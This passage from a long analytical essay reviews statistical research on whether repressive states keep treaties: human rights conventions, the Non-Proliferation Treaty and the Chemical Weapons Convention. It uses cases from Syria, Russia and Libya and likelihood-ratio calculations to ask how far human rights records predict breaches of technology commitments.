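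Comparing the later records of two states that each had a 60% chance of joining the torture convention, only one of which joined, gives better evidence of a treaty effect than comparing a keen joiner with a state that refuses nearly everything. Lupu found that the women's convention had significantly improved women's political, economic and social rights. He found that neither the torture convention nor the civil rights covenant had a significant effect, good or bad, on violence by the state. A Duck of Minerva blogger who had concluded from earlier work that treaties make things worse wrote in *Human Rights Treaties are Like Virginity Pledges, Part Deux* that this conclusion had been overstated.

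Lupu's method also has a gap. A state's long record of joining treaties shows its usual preferences, but ratification often follows a change of government. If a new president ratifies the torture convention and reforms the police in the same year, her country's record would not show that her preferences differed from those of earlier governments.

Hill and Lupu find the same contrast between women's rights and torture, although they handled selection differently. The women's convention has no stronger enforcement than the others. The most likely explanation is that it threatens rulers less, because a dictator can add women to a powerless parliament and stay in office, but may not survive without the secret police. This fits the view that compliance depends on the agreement, since the same governments under equally weak supervision kept one kind of promise better than another.

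The ease of proving a breach may also matter. In a second 2013 article, *Best Evidence*, Lupu argued that domestic courts can enforce the civil rights covenant only when victims can produce evidence. A newspaper can easily prove that the government closed it, but a man whom the police beat in a cell usually can't prove the beating. Lupu found that joining the covenant improved freedom of speech, association, assembly and religion, but did not generally reduce torture, killing and disappearance.

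### Stricter standards over time

The negative results all depend on yearly scores, and the standards behind those scores have become stricter. Christopher Fariss's correction for this change alters the results. If a state ratified the torture convention in 1995 and then treated its prisoners slightly better, its uncorrected score could still fall because the standard had tightened.

| Year | Real level of abuse | Added by stricter judgement | Recorded score |
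|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 2005 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 3.3 |

The recorded scores would show the state getting worse after ratifying, although it got better. Because most ratifications came late in the period, this error would affect the whole sample in the same direction.

Fariss needed a record whose standard had not changed. In *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014), he used lists of genocides, mass killings and similar events, which researchers compile afterwards and correct as new evidence appears. His statistical model kept the standard behind these lists fixed and let the standard behind the yearly reports change. The lists showed fewer killings over time while the yearly scores hardly improved, and the model attributed the growing gap to stricter judgement. Members of the torture convention looked worse than other states when he kept every standard fixed,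 but better when he let the standard for the reports change. His later article found a similar positive result for other UN human rights treaties.

David Cingranelli, who helped create the CIRI scores, and Mikhail Filippov objected in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* (2018). Most states commit no mass killings in any given year, so a long run of zeros is weak evidence of whether their police beat suspects. If the model treats those zeros as reliable evidence of good treatment, a decline in mass killing produces an apparent decline in torture. Fariss replied that the improvement remains when he changes how the model uses the data on killing.

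The dispute matters more for whether human rights have improved worldwide than for whether treaties work, because a change in standards that affects all states equally can't distort comparisons between states in the same year. Much of the apparent harm from ratification in Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's 2005 study vanished once each year had its own baseline, so there is good reason to drop the idea that ratification makes torture worse. Fariss's positive result is weaker evidence that ratification improves treatment, because it shows a correlation between two things that both became more common over the same decades.

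### Trends older than the treaties

Chilton and Posner, two law professors at the University of Chicago, argue that respect for rights had been changing long before the UN treaties existed, so researchers whose data begin in the 1970s or 1980s can mistake an old trend for the effect of a new treaty.

If a country's score on an index of abuse has fallen by 0.02 a year since 1900, and keeps falling at that rate after the country ratifies the torture convention in 1990, its average for the 1990s will be 0.2 lower than its average for the 1980s. A researcher who simply compares the two decades will attribute the whole drop to the treaty. The proper test is whether the index fell faster after 1990 than before. A researcher whose data start in 1980 has only ten noisy years from which to estimate the earlier rate.

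Giving each year its own baseline doesn't solve this problem, because the countries that later ratified may already have been improving faster than the others. This is the selection effect again, but it involves countries' trends, while matching usually accounts for their levels.

Hathaway points out that human rights treaties might improve practices everywhere, including in countries that never join, by changing what people regard as acceptable. If so, members and non-members would improve together, and no comparison between them could detect the effect. The argument about trends therefore leaves a treaty effect unproven but doesn't rule one out. The same limit applies to the 2022 meta-analysis, which found no measurable effect of human rights treaties in the intended direction.

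If treaties improve the conduct of members and non-members equally, however, knowing that a particular state has signed does not help a partner predict what that state will do.

### Why a torturer would sign a ban on torture

Hathaway assumes that repressive governments gain something by ratifying human rights treaties, as do Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui. But Nielsen and Simmons found hardly any rewards for ratifiers. They did not even find that the US State Department praised states for signing the torture convention. Governments may still ratify in the hope of rewards that never come, but these findings make it harder to believe that they ratify mainly to win over foreign governments.

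Hollyer and Rosendorff think dictators sign human rights treaties with a domestic audience in mind. Of the 129 authoritarian regimes in their sample, which covers 1985 to 1996, 74 never signed the torture convention. Those that went on to sign scored about a third of a standard deviation worse on torture than those that never did. If signing had no drawbacks, it is hard to see why so many of the milder dictatorships stayed out.

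Hollyer and Rosendorff argue that signing the Convention against Torture is risky for a ruler who tortures and may one day lose power. Members must prosecute or extradite torturers found on their territory, so a deposed dictator who has signed has more to fear. By signing and then torturing anyway, a ruler shows the opposition that he intends to stay in power. The opposition becomes less hopeful and reduces its efforts to remove him.

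The logic is the same as in Posner's example of the gift. Suppose two rulers both torture, and one values staying in office at 100 while the other values it at 20. If a ruler signs the treaty, signing discourages the opposition and his chance of losing power is 20%. If he does not sign, the opposition presses on and the chance is 50%. A ruler who signs and then loses power can expect a punishment worth 40.

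| | Signs | Does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler who values office at 100 | 80 − 8 = 72 | 50 |
| Ruler who values office at 20 | 16 − 8 = 8 | 10 |

Only the determined ruler signs, so the opposition is right to be discouraged. If the punishment were only 5, the expected loss from it would be 1, and the less determined ruler would sign too, because he would get 15 by signing instead of 10. The opposition could then learn nothing about a ruler's determination from the fact that he signed.

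Chile shows that the risk of prosecution can be real. Augusto Pinochet's military government ratified the convention in September 1988. British police arrested him in London ten years later, and in 1999 the House of Lords decided that he had no immunity for torture after December 1988, by which time Chile, Spain and Britain had all joined. The British government eventually sent him home on grounds of ill health. But the dictators in Hollyer and Rosendorff's sample decided whether to ratify before that arrest, when the danger must have looked remote. If they didn't take it seriously, ratifying could not distinguish the rulers most determined to stay in power from the rest.

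Hollyer and Rosendorff give three reasons why rulers who sign stay in power longer: determined rulers are more likely to sign, the opposition gives up sooner, and rulers who fear prosecution try harder to stay in office. Only the second reason depends on the opposition noticing the signature. Determined rulers would outlast others even if they signed for an unrelated reason. Evidence that opposition activity fell after signing would settle whether the opposition responds to the signature, but Hollyer and Rosendorff call that evidence only suggestive.

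The political scientist James Vreeland had offered another explanation in 2008. He argued that dictatorships that allow opposition parties torture more people because more critics go too far, and that the same parties press the government to sign human rights treaties. The presence of opposition parties would then explain why torture and signing go together, and Vreeland found that the link became statistically insignificant once he accounted for these parties.

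Hollyer and Rosendorff reply that this happens only when the analysis also includes many other controls, and that the estimated size of the link hardly changes. They also ask why an opposition would demand a treaty that does not bind the government. Simmons's account weakens this objection, since campaigners may want a promise they can quote even if no court will enforce it. People in opposition also often push for things that turn out not to work.

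The models also differ on what happens to torture after a dictator signs. In Hollyer and Rosendorff's account, a quieter opposition gives him less reason to torture, but fear of losing office gives him more. Torture appeared to fall in their data. In a later article (2012), they described the effect on autocracies' human rights performance as small at best.

### Secure leaders and insecure leaders

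An average effect near zero may hide responses by some governments, because others respond in the opposite way or not at all. In *Treaties, Tenure, and Torture* (2013), Courtenay Conrad and Emily Ritter argued that a human rights treaty makes repression more tempting to a leader by encouraging people to protest, but also riskier for him by giving courts more grounds to act against him.

Conrad and Ritter expected the torture convention to restrain secure leaders and make little difference to insecure ones, and their data supported this. They reasoned that a leader who might soon lose power worries mostly about protests, and will torture if it keeps him in office because a court case years away matters little to him. A leader who expects to stay in office for years has less to fear from protests and more to fear from litigation. *Contentious Compliance* (2019), their book, develops the argument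 into a general theory in which treaties restrain repression most where leaders have the most to lose.

This seriously challenges the habit of treating the worst abusers as hopeless, and it resembles the argument from patience. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui pooled all repressive states, so averaging might have hidden an effect on the secure ones.

But this mechanism works only if a secure leader has some reason to fear the courts. In a one-party state whose judges take instructions from the party, the courts put hardly any pressure on a leader, however long the leader expects to rule. Conrad and Ritter's result gives more reason to trust a secure government with fairly independent judges than a secure government without them, and a human rights score alone doesn't distinguish the two.

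### Why a significant result may predict nothing

Nearly every finding so far has been about whether a difference is statistically significant, meaning larger than chance would usually produce. A significant difference may still be useless for predicting what a particular government will do. Suppose researchers have 5,000 yearly observations of states that ratified a treaty and 5,000 of states that did not, and abuse occurs in 52% of the first set and 49% of the second. With so many observations, chance would produce a gap that large only about three times in a thousand, so the result is highly significant.

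Without knowing which states ratified, the best guess is always "abuse", which is right in 50.5% of cases. Knowing which states ratified, the best guess is "abuse" for those states and "no abuse" for the rest, which is right in 51.5% of cases. The significant finding therefore improves predictive accuracy by one percentage point.

A second problem is that a model with many factors will partly fit accidents in the data used to build it, and those accidents won't recur. Daniel Hill and Zachary Jones (2014), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Explanations for State Repression*, dealt with both problems by testing the usual explanations on data their models had not seen. They used cross-validation, in which a researcher sets aside one part of the data, fits the model to the rest, predicts the missing part, and repeats the process until every part has been predicted. If a factor matters, the predictions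 should get noticeably better when the model includes it.

They also used random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree is built from a different random sample of the observations and splits them by simple questions, such as whether a country is at war. To see how much a factor contributes, a researcher shuffles its values at random and measures how much worse the predictions become.

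Few of the factors that earlier scholars had identified as causes of repression substantially improved the predictions. Democracy predicted some kinds of abuse well and others less well, and Hill and Jones think that overlapping definitions explain part of its success. A government that imprisons its opponents can hardly score well as a democracy, so one measure predicts the other almost automatically. Features of a country's domestic legal system were strong predictors, as were some economic and demographic conditions.

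Domestic law's success in predicting repression supports the third view, that a poor record matters as a sign of missing institutions. If courts and legal guarantees predict repression well, repression should also be a fair indicator of weak courts, so a partner who can't judge another country's courts directly may learn something about them from its human rights record. This doesn't show that the record adds anything once the partner knows about the courts.

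Hill and Jones tried to predict repression, whereas a government deciding whether to trust a technology pledge would be using repression to predict other conduct. Hill and Jones's method would suit that task well. A researcher would first predict breaches from each state's interest in the technology, its capability and the quality of verification, then add the human rights record and see whether predictions for unseen cases improved. If they did not, the record would not be needed for prediction, even if its link with breaches were highly statistically significant.

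### What a signature from a repressive state is worth

Some signatures reveal more than others, and Hathaway's figures show that the difference can be large. The torture convention has an optional clause, Article 21, that lets other members file complaints against a state that has accepted it. Hathaway calculated how often states at each level of torture had accepted the convention, and how often they had accepted the clause, among countries with a democracy score of 6 or more.

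| Torture rating | Had ratified the convention | Had accepted complaints by other states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (little or none) | 49% | 42% |
| 2 | 60% | 33% |
| 3 | 47% | 18% |
| 4 | 40% | 8% |
| 5 (rampant) | 51% | 2% |

Knowing whether a country has joined the torture convention barely helps predict whether it tortures. If equal numbers of countries were at the best and worst levels of the torture scale, 51 of every 100 members at those two levels would come from the worst. Among countries that had also accepted the convention's complaints clause, only about 5 of every 100 would. The clause adds no further limit on torture. It only makes it easier for others to complain, and the countries with the most to hide mostly did not accept it.

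A partner who already knows that a state is repressive learns little more from an ordinary ratification. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui found that the worst abusers were equally likely to improve whether or not they ratified, so ratification must be about equally common among those that improve and those that do not, which gives a likelihood ratio close to 1. Hollyer and Rosendorff also cite an estimate by Emilia Powell and Jeffrey Staton that in an average year 83% of the members of the Convention against Torture broke some part of it and 42% broke it systematically.

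These figures do not apply directly to promises about technology. Torturing a prisoner harms no other government, but a secret export of nerve gas or a hidden military programme may harm many, so other governments have much more reason to watch for a breach and punish it. Rulers also have less reason to break technology commitments. Some dictators would lose power if they stopped repressing people, but few would lose it by reporting an accident in an AI laboratory. For both reasons, governments are likely to find most technology commitments easier to keep than human rights treaties.

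Human rights treaties are a much closer comparison when a technology commitment protects a state's own citizens, as a limit on facial recognition does. As with those treaties, other states lose little from a breach, victims struggle to prove it, and the ruler has a strong motive to cheat. The torture convention's record is a good guide to how far to trust such a promise. A repressive government's promise to let foreign inspectors examine the system would be much better evidence that it intends to comply, because a state that means to cheat has more reason to refuse inspection.

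## Whether repressive states break weapons treaties more often

Governments watch one another's weapons much more closely than one another's prisons, because hidden weapons threaten neighbouring countries in a way that torture does not. They have also built better ways to check whether states comply with weapons treaties. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai contrasts most human rights treaties with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which has an organisation that carries out routine and special inspections. If repressive governments keep any promises well, they should keep those in weapons treaties, because cheating is riskier and complying rarely threatens a ruler's hold on power.

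### Syria and the chemical weapons ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Its 193 parties promise never to make, keep or use chemical weapons, and to declare and destroy any they already have. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the declarations and watch the destruction.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in the autumn of 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. Bashar al-Assad's government, one of the world's most repressive, declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and by the middle of 2014 ships had carried the last of them out of the country. But Assad's forces went on using chlorine and sarin. An OPCW team with a mandate to name the perpetrators in Syria has published five reports on seven attacks, and it blames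 government forces for six and Islamic State for the other.

The latest report concerns Kafr Zeita, where a helicopter dropped at least one pressurised cylinder on a cave system on 1 October 2016 and injured 35 people. More than nine years later, the team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Tiger Forces of the Syrian air force controlled the helicopter, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). If Syria's partners had waited nine years to react, the minimum weight on the future needed to deter cheating in the repeated game would have been about 0.93 instead of 0.5. They reacted sooner, though not quickly. In April 2021 the treaty's members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done so to any member.

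Syria's declaration was also incomplete. Since 2014 inspectors have raised 26 problems with it and settled seven. The other 19 involve large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria may never have declared, and more than 100 sites may have been involved in the programme.

Assad fell in December 2024, and Syria's new government has let inspectors back in and handed over 34 boxes of documents. It says it lacks the resources and expertise to finish the job alone, and the OPCW agrees. But in August 2025, chemical weapons experts who had worked for Assad told inspectors about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo, and the inspectors advised the authorities to keep them there. When a team arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them, and promised an investigation. Further site visits were on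 hold in March 2026 because of conflict in the region, according to Rev's transcript *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026).

The Chayeses' explanation, that states mostly break treaties for lack of capacity, may well fit the lost cylinders, but it doesn't fit Assad's helicopter attacks. Within a year or so, Syria went from deliberately cheating on the treaty to something closer to muddle, which is a reason to judge governments rather than countries.

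### What inspectors established about Russia

Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents, more than any other country, and finished destroying them under OPCW supervision in September 2017. In March 2018, Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent living in Salisbury, England, collapsed with his daughter after touching a door handle that someone had coated with Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. They survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died after handling a discarded bottle of it.

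OPCW laboratories confirmed what the poison was but did not say who had used it. Outside Syria, the OPCW has no standing mandate to identify perpetrators, so its members would have to authorize each investigation separately. Most of the case against Russia, and all of the case against Sudan, therefore comes from other governments.

| Incident | What the OPCW established | What governments concluded |
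|---|---|---|
| Salisbury, 2018 | The poison was a Novichok agent | Britain blamed Russian military intelligence |
| Alexei Navalny, Russian opposition leader, 2020 | A Novichok-type agent was in his body | Germany and others blamed the Russian state |
| War in Ukraine | Battlefield samples contained CS, a riot control gas | The United States said Russia had used CS and chloropicrin, a choking agent |
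| Navalny's death in prison, 2024 | No finding | Five European governments found the toxin epibatidine in his remains |
| Civil war in Sudan, 2024 | No finding | The United States said the army had used chemical weapons |

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows police to use CS, a tear gas, on rioters but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. Russia and Ukraine accuse each other of doing so, and the OPCW has confirmed in three reports that the gas was present.

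If the governments in the right-hand column are correct, Russia gave up thousands of tonnes of ageing battlefield gas, whose destruction foreigners could check and which its generals had little objection to losing, but kept small amounts of poison that its security services wanted and inspectors could not easily find. Downs and Jones would expect this, since the value of complying differed between parts of the same treaty.

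Several of these breaches are also human rights abuses. Assad's air force gassed Syrian towns, and the poisoning of Navalny targeted Russia's best-known dissident. A researcher who lowers Syria's human rights score for killing its own people and an investigator who blames it for the attack on Kafr Zeita are partly recording the same acts, so bad human rights records will correlate with chemical breaches almost by definition. The correlation is still useful to a treaty partner, but it should be strongest for weapons that a government can use against its own population.

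### Breaches that came out after a government fell

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped write it and then secretly expanded its germ weapons programme. Much of the work went on in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as civilian pharmaceutical research centres and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had strong suspicions but little proof until a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

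Thousands of people knew about the breach, and for more than a decade almost none of them could safely report it. This strongly supports the view that courts and a free press matter. But the comparison with the United States is weaker than it looks. President Nixon had given up germ weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because his advisers thought they added little to a nuclear arsenal, so the United States lost little by complying. Apartheid South Africa, which joined the treaty in 1975, ran a secret chemical and biological programme in the 1980s even though it had working courts and elections for its white minority.

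Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, called safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency's Board of Governors has found six states in breach of their safeguards agreements: Iraq (1991), Romania (1992), North Korea (1993), Libya (2004), Iran (2005, and again in June 2025) and Syria (2011). All six breaches began under repressive governments. Romania's breach came to light only because the government that replaced Nicolae Ceaușescu reported that his scientists had secretly separated a small amount of plutonium in 1985.

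South Korea is not on the list of states formally found non-compliant. In 2004 it admitted that its scientists had enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium in 2000 without telling the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency's board expressed serious concern but made no formal finding. Jeffrey Kaplow points out in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions* that finding a state non-compliant is a political decision made by the board. Leniency was reasonable because the experiment was tiny and South Korea cooperated afterwards. Even so, a list of formal findings makes democracies look slightly more compliant than they are.

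Kaplow counts weapons programmes instead of formal findings. Apart from the five states that the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons, 16 states have had an active programme since 1968. Nine of them belonged to the treaty during at least part of their programme: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Romania, South Korea, Syria, Taiwan and Yugoslavia. All nine had authoritarian governments at the time, and only North Korea got a bomb. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later. India and Israel, both democracies, built nuclear weapons without breaking the treaty because they never joined it. The same selection effect makes democracies look more faithful to the ban than they would if all of them had signed.

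Democracies also make false promises about weapons. In 1992 India and Pakistan each pledged never to develop or acquire chemical weapons. When India joined the Chemical Weapons Convention five years later, it declared a stockpile of about 1,000 tonnes. It then destroyed the stockpile on schedule under inspection.

### Dictators who rule alone

Until about 2012, most researchers thought that democracies and dictatorships were equally likely to seek nuclear weapons. In *Making it Personal*, Way and Weeks (2012) argue that researchers thought so because earlier studies treated all dictatorships alike. They study personalist regimes separately. In these regimes, one leader controls appointments, the security forces and the ruling party, as Saddam Hussein did in Iraq and Muammar Gaddafi did in Libya.

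A dictator who fears a coup has unusual reasons to want nuclear weapons. A competent army might overthrow him, so he keeps his officers weak and divided, which leaves him exposed to foreign attack. Nuclear weapons deter foreign attackers, and they stay under the control of scientists, who cannot easily mount a coup. No one at home can refuse him the money for them.

Way and Weeks looked at every regime in every year from 1946 to 2009. They used two rival lists of dates for nuclear programmes because researchers disagree about when some programmes began and ended.

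| Share of years spent pursuing nuclear weapons | Personalist regimes | All other regimes |
|---|---|---|
| Jo and Gartzke's dates | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| Singh and Way's dates | 7% | 2.1% |

After Way and Weeks allowed for a state's number of land borders, material power and income, the odds of pursuing nuclear weapons were five to six times as high for personalist regimes. Part of the gap could reflect inefficient programmes that lasted longer, such as Libya's, which ran for 33 years without producing a weapon. So Way and Weeks also tested how soon regimes started a programme, ignoring how long it lasted. In their basic model, personalist regimes were about two and a half times as likely to start one in a given year. With only 15 to 17 starts in the data, this result was less statistically significant, and in some versions of the model it fell short of the usual standard.

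A human rights score groups very different dictatorships together. Way and Weeks classify China as personalist under Mao but not under Jiang Zemin, when its human rights record was still bad. A partner who knows only that a government is repressive doesn't know whether it is personalist, which is the distinction that best predicts a nuclear programme.

Way and Weeks's measure of institutions includes a little repression, however, because one of the eight questions they use to identify personalist rule is whether dissenting officers, or officers from particular regions or ethnic groups, have been murdered, imprisoned or exiled. Their data also include states that never joined the NPT and years before it existed, so a state could seek the bomb without breaking a promise.

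Kaplow's study comes closer to the question because it covers only NPT members, from 1968 to 2010. Each step towards democracy on a 21-point scale was associated with about 40% lower odds of pursuing nuclear weapons. The study includes only nine violators, too few to trust the exact figure. But the direction is plausible, because the democracies that most wanted a bomb had stayed out of the treaty and were therefore not in the sample.

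### Whether the nuclear treaty restrains its members

The torture convention made no measurable difference to the worst abusers. The NPT may have been more effective. Of 13 statistical studies on whether it limits the spread of nuclear weapons, six found less proliferation among members and seven found mixed results or no significant link. To address the selection effect, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu in 2016 compared country-years that looked alike except for treaty membership, much as Lupu had done for human rights treaties.

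*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an account from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives Fuhrmann and Lupu's main result. In any year, the estimated chance that a state was pursuing nuclear weapons was 1.14% for treaty members and 6.65% for non-members. According to the same account, this may overstate the treaty's effect because governments that want a bomb hide it. Two states can look identical to a researcher even though one secretly wants a bomb and stays out of the treaty for that reason. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their finding.

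The account also describes how a treaty can restrain a government that never wanted it. A country joins under leaders with no interest in nuclear weapons, and a later leader regrets the decision. Leaving would mean expelling the inspectors, which would alert every powerful government that might impose sanctions or attack, so the later leader stays in. Only North Korea has left, and according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* no state has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* notes that neither the NPT nor the IAEA has the power to enforce the treaty, so the threat comes from other states that act on what inspectors find.

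A member may also be more likely to keep the promise if others do. In 1962 the UN Secretary-General asked governments under what conditions they would give up the right to nuclear weapons, and most of the 62 that replied said they would do so only if their neighbours did. Kaplow tested this by measuring, for each year, the change in the number of NPT members seeking nuclear weapons over the previous three years. An increase of one was associated with roughly double the odds that a given member was seeking them itself.

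The effect was almost entirely limited to the minority of members that already resembled past violators. For them, a shift from a slightly improving human rights trend to a slightly worsening one raised the probability of pursuing weapons by about 25 percentage points. The effect appeared only after about a quarter of members had accepted full inspections. Before then, a year without reported violations could have meant either that states were complying or that no one was checking.

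Some of the link is automatic, because a state that starts a programme adds to the count of violators that is supposed to predict its behaviour. But the link remained statistically significant when Kaplow counted only violations outside a state's own region, which leaves out its own programme. He did this to check that he was not just measuring neighbours frightening one another. The 1990s were the first decade of the nuclear age in which no new country started a programme. South Africa gave up its bombs that decade, and Argentina and Brazil ended their programmes.

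On this evidence, a repressive government was more likely to keep its promise about nuclear weapons in 1995, when most other treaty members were visibly keeping theirs, than in 1975, even though its human rights record was much the same in both years.

### Prisoners, civilians and poison gas

*When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), by the political scientist James Morrow, reports that democracies were more likely to comply with a treaty on the conduct of war if they had ratified it, but that ratification made no difference to how non-democracies behaved. Ratification therefore helped predict compliance only among democracies. This finding is closer to the third view than to the first, because it concerns regime type rather than cruelty as such.

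*Gaming the Laws of War*, in New Rambler Review, describes Morrow's data as covering all wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1899 to the Gulf War of 1991. For each pair of enemies, Morrow scored how well each side kept the rules on nine subjects, such as prisoners and civilians. He found that compliance was better when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, since each could then expect restraint and answer a violation in kind. A dictatorship's ratification may therefore still matter a little, through its effect on the enemy.

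Compliance has varied greatly with the subject of the treaty. Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, reports that armies have generally kept the treaties on chemical weapons and generally failed to keep limits on attacking civilians, while the rules on prisoners have worked in some wars and not in others. He argues that compliance is worst where individuals have the most scope to break a rule. Any frightened or vengeful soldier can shoot a prisoner, but a gas attack takes shells, training and orders from above.

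Morrow's book opens with the American bombing of Fukuoka, which burned 22% of the Japanese city on the night of 19 June 1945. On 15 August, after the emperor had announced the surrender, Japanese officers took 17 captured American airmen outside the city and beheaded them. A Japanese law of 1942 had made air raids on Japan a crime punishable by death. Japan's government was brutal, but the United States, a democracy, had also given up on sparing civilians. When the armies of both kinds of government break the same sort of rule, a government's treatment of its own people does little to predict which armies will break it.

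### Counting the parties to the chemical weapons ban

Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, conclude that authoritarian regimes are more prone to break such agreements than democracies. Their four cases are Germany's evasion of the disarmament clauses of the Treaty of Versailles, the Soviet Union's forbidden radar at Krasnoyarsk, and the hidden weapons programmes of Iraq and North Korea. Three of the four governments were authoritarian. The exception, Weimar Germany, was a democracy that never accepted a treaty imposed on it after a lost war.

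But all four cases are violations, as Koch and colleagues acknowledge. To know whether authoritarian rule is a warning sign, we also need to know how common it is among states that kept their agreements. If three quarters of those states were authoritarian too, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and authoritarian rule would not help predict violations.

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a proper count of violators because nearly every state belongs to it and the U.S. government publishes an assessment of members' compliance every year. In its *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2024), which covers 2023, the U.S. State Department judged four parties to be in breach: Syria, Russia, Iran and Myanmar. The complaints against Iran and Myanmar are largely about failures to declare old weapons activities. The United States added a fifth country,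 Sudan, in 2025.

Freedom House's 100-point scale is a better measure of human rights records than the State Department's reports, because the State Department also judges which states have broken the treaty. However, the scale covers political freedom as well as physical abuse, and Freedom House long depended on American government grants. The worst-scoring quarter of the 193 parties is 48 states, with a cut-off of roughly 30 points. All five accused states score far below that.

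| | Judged in breach | Not judged in breach | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-scoring quarter | 5 | 43 | 48 |
| Other parties | 0 | 145 | 145 |
| All | 5 | 188 | 193 |

Five of 193 states, or 2.6%, are in breach. All five are among the 48 states in the worst quarter for human rights, where the rate is 10.4%. Of the 188 states not in breach, 43, or 22.9%, are in that quarter, so the likelihood ratio is 100 divided by 22.9, or about 4.4. If human rights records were unrelated to breaches, the chance that all five would fall in the worst quarter would be about one in 1,200.

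That is a strong link, but 43 of the 48 repressive parties have never appeared on the list. This is possible because breaches are rare. Before we know anything about a party, the odds that it is in breach are 5 to 188. Being in the worst quarter multiplies those odds by 4.4, to 5 to 43. Assuming that every party in that quarter is cheating would therefore be wrong nine times out of ten, though on these figures no party outside it is in breach.

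The ratio also couldn't have been much higher. When nearly every state complies, about a quarter of the compliant states must fall in the worst quarter, so the ratio would be only a little above 4 even if every violator were in that quarter.

### The eight states that declared stockpiles

Most parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention never had chemical weapons and couldn't easily make them, so their compliance is weak evidence that they keep difficult commitments. Eight states declared stockpiles when they joined: Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, South Korea, Syria and the United States. The United States once held more than 30,000 tons (Wheaton, 2026, *Chemical stockpile destruction milestone leaves lasting legacy*) and destroyed the last of it in July 2023. All eight have now destroyed what they declared.

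Two of the eight states, Russia and Syria, are on the American list, so the base rate among the eight is 25% instead of 2.6%. Libya, Russia and Syria are clearly in the worst quarter, but Iraq, which scores about 30, is borderline. The rate among the repressive states is therefore two in four if Iraq is counted and two in three if it isn't.

| Parties counted | Who judged | In breach | Base rate | Rate in worst quarter | Likelihood ratio |
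|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 193 | United States | 5 | 2.6% | 10.4% (5 of 48) | 4.4 |
| All 193 | OPCW | 1 | 0.5% | 2.1% (1 of 48) | 4.1 |
| Eight with stockpiles, Iraq outside the quarter | United States | 2 | 25% | 67% (2 of 3) | 6 |
| Eight with stockpiles, Iraq inside the quarter | United States | 2 | 25% | 50% (2 of 4) | 3 |

A single point on Freedom House's scale could therefore halve the ratio. Libya makes the count even less certain, because after rebels overthrew Gaddafi in 2011, the new authorities found mustard gas shells he had never declared. If Gaddafi's government counts as a third violator and Iraq stays outside the quarter, every repressive state in the group broke the treaty and no other state did, so the ratio has no finite value. If Iraq is inside the quarter, the ratio is 5. Albania and the United States also missed deadlines for destroying their stockpiles, which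 a strict reader would call breaches.

A declared stockpile is a better warning than a poor human rights record. Two of the five violators had declared one, compared with six of the 188 other parties, a likelihood ratio of about 12.5. That figure also rests on very few cases, but it makes sense, since a state that has built a weapon before knows how to do it and has wanted one.

### Undetected breaches and partisan accusations

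These counts include only discovered breaches. The histories of Libya, Romania, the Soviet Union and Syria suggest that a closed government can hide a breach until it falls, so the 43 repressive parties with no verdict against them probably include some violators. The 145 others may include a few as well. If there were five undiscovered breaches in each group, the rate in the worst quarter would double to 21%, but the likelihood ratio would drop from 4.4 to about 3.1, making a state's human rights record a weaker predictor of breaches.

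The timing of the scores also makes a state's human rights record look more predictive than it would be for a treaty partner, who has to judge the state when it signs. When Russia ratified in 1997, Freedom House rated it "Partly Free". If Russia was outside the worst quarter at that point, that quarter would have included only four of the five violators, and the ratio would be about 3.4.

The ratio also depends on who makes the accusations. The State Department bases its arms control verdicts on evidence from American intelligence agencies (U.S. State Department, 2025), which look hardest at America's adversaries. The United States had sanctioned Syria, Iran and Russia for other reasons before it issued the verdicts. Other governments accuse different states. In October 2025, Russia again accused Ukraine of making chemical weapons, although every earlier claim of this kind had proved groundless,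 according to *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* by FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank. If Russia's accusation were accepted and Ukraine added to the five, the ratio would fall to 3.6.

The OPCW's findings are less open to this objection, but they cover only one country because the organisation's members have not given it the power to name perpetrators anywhere else. In Sudan, it has received no request backed by enough evidence, and its head told members in March 2026 that he had no authority to act without one. Relying on American verdicts instead carries some risk. Before the 2003 invasion, the United States wrongly claimed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, the best-known false alarm about a banned weapon. Saddam Hussein's terrible human rights record and his real breaches in the 1980s and early 1990s made the claim easy to believe.

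## How one state's compliance varies across export controls and industrial pledges

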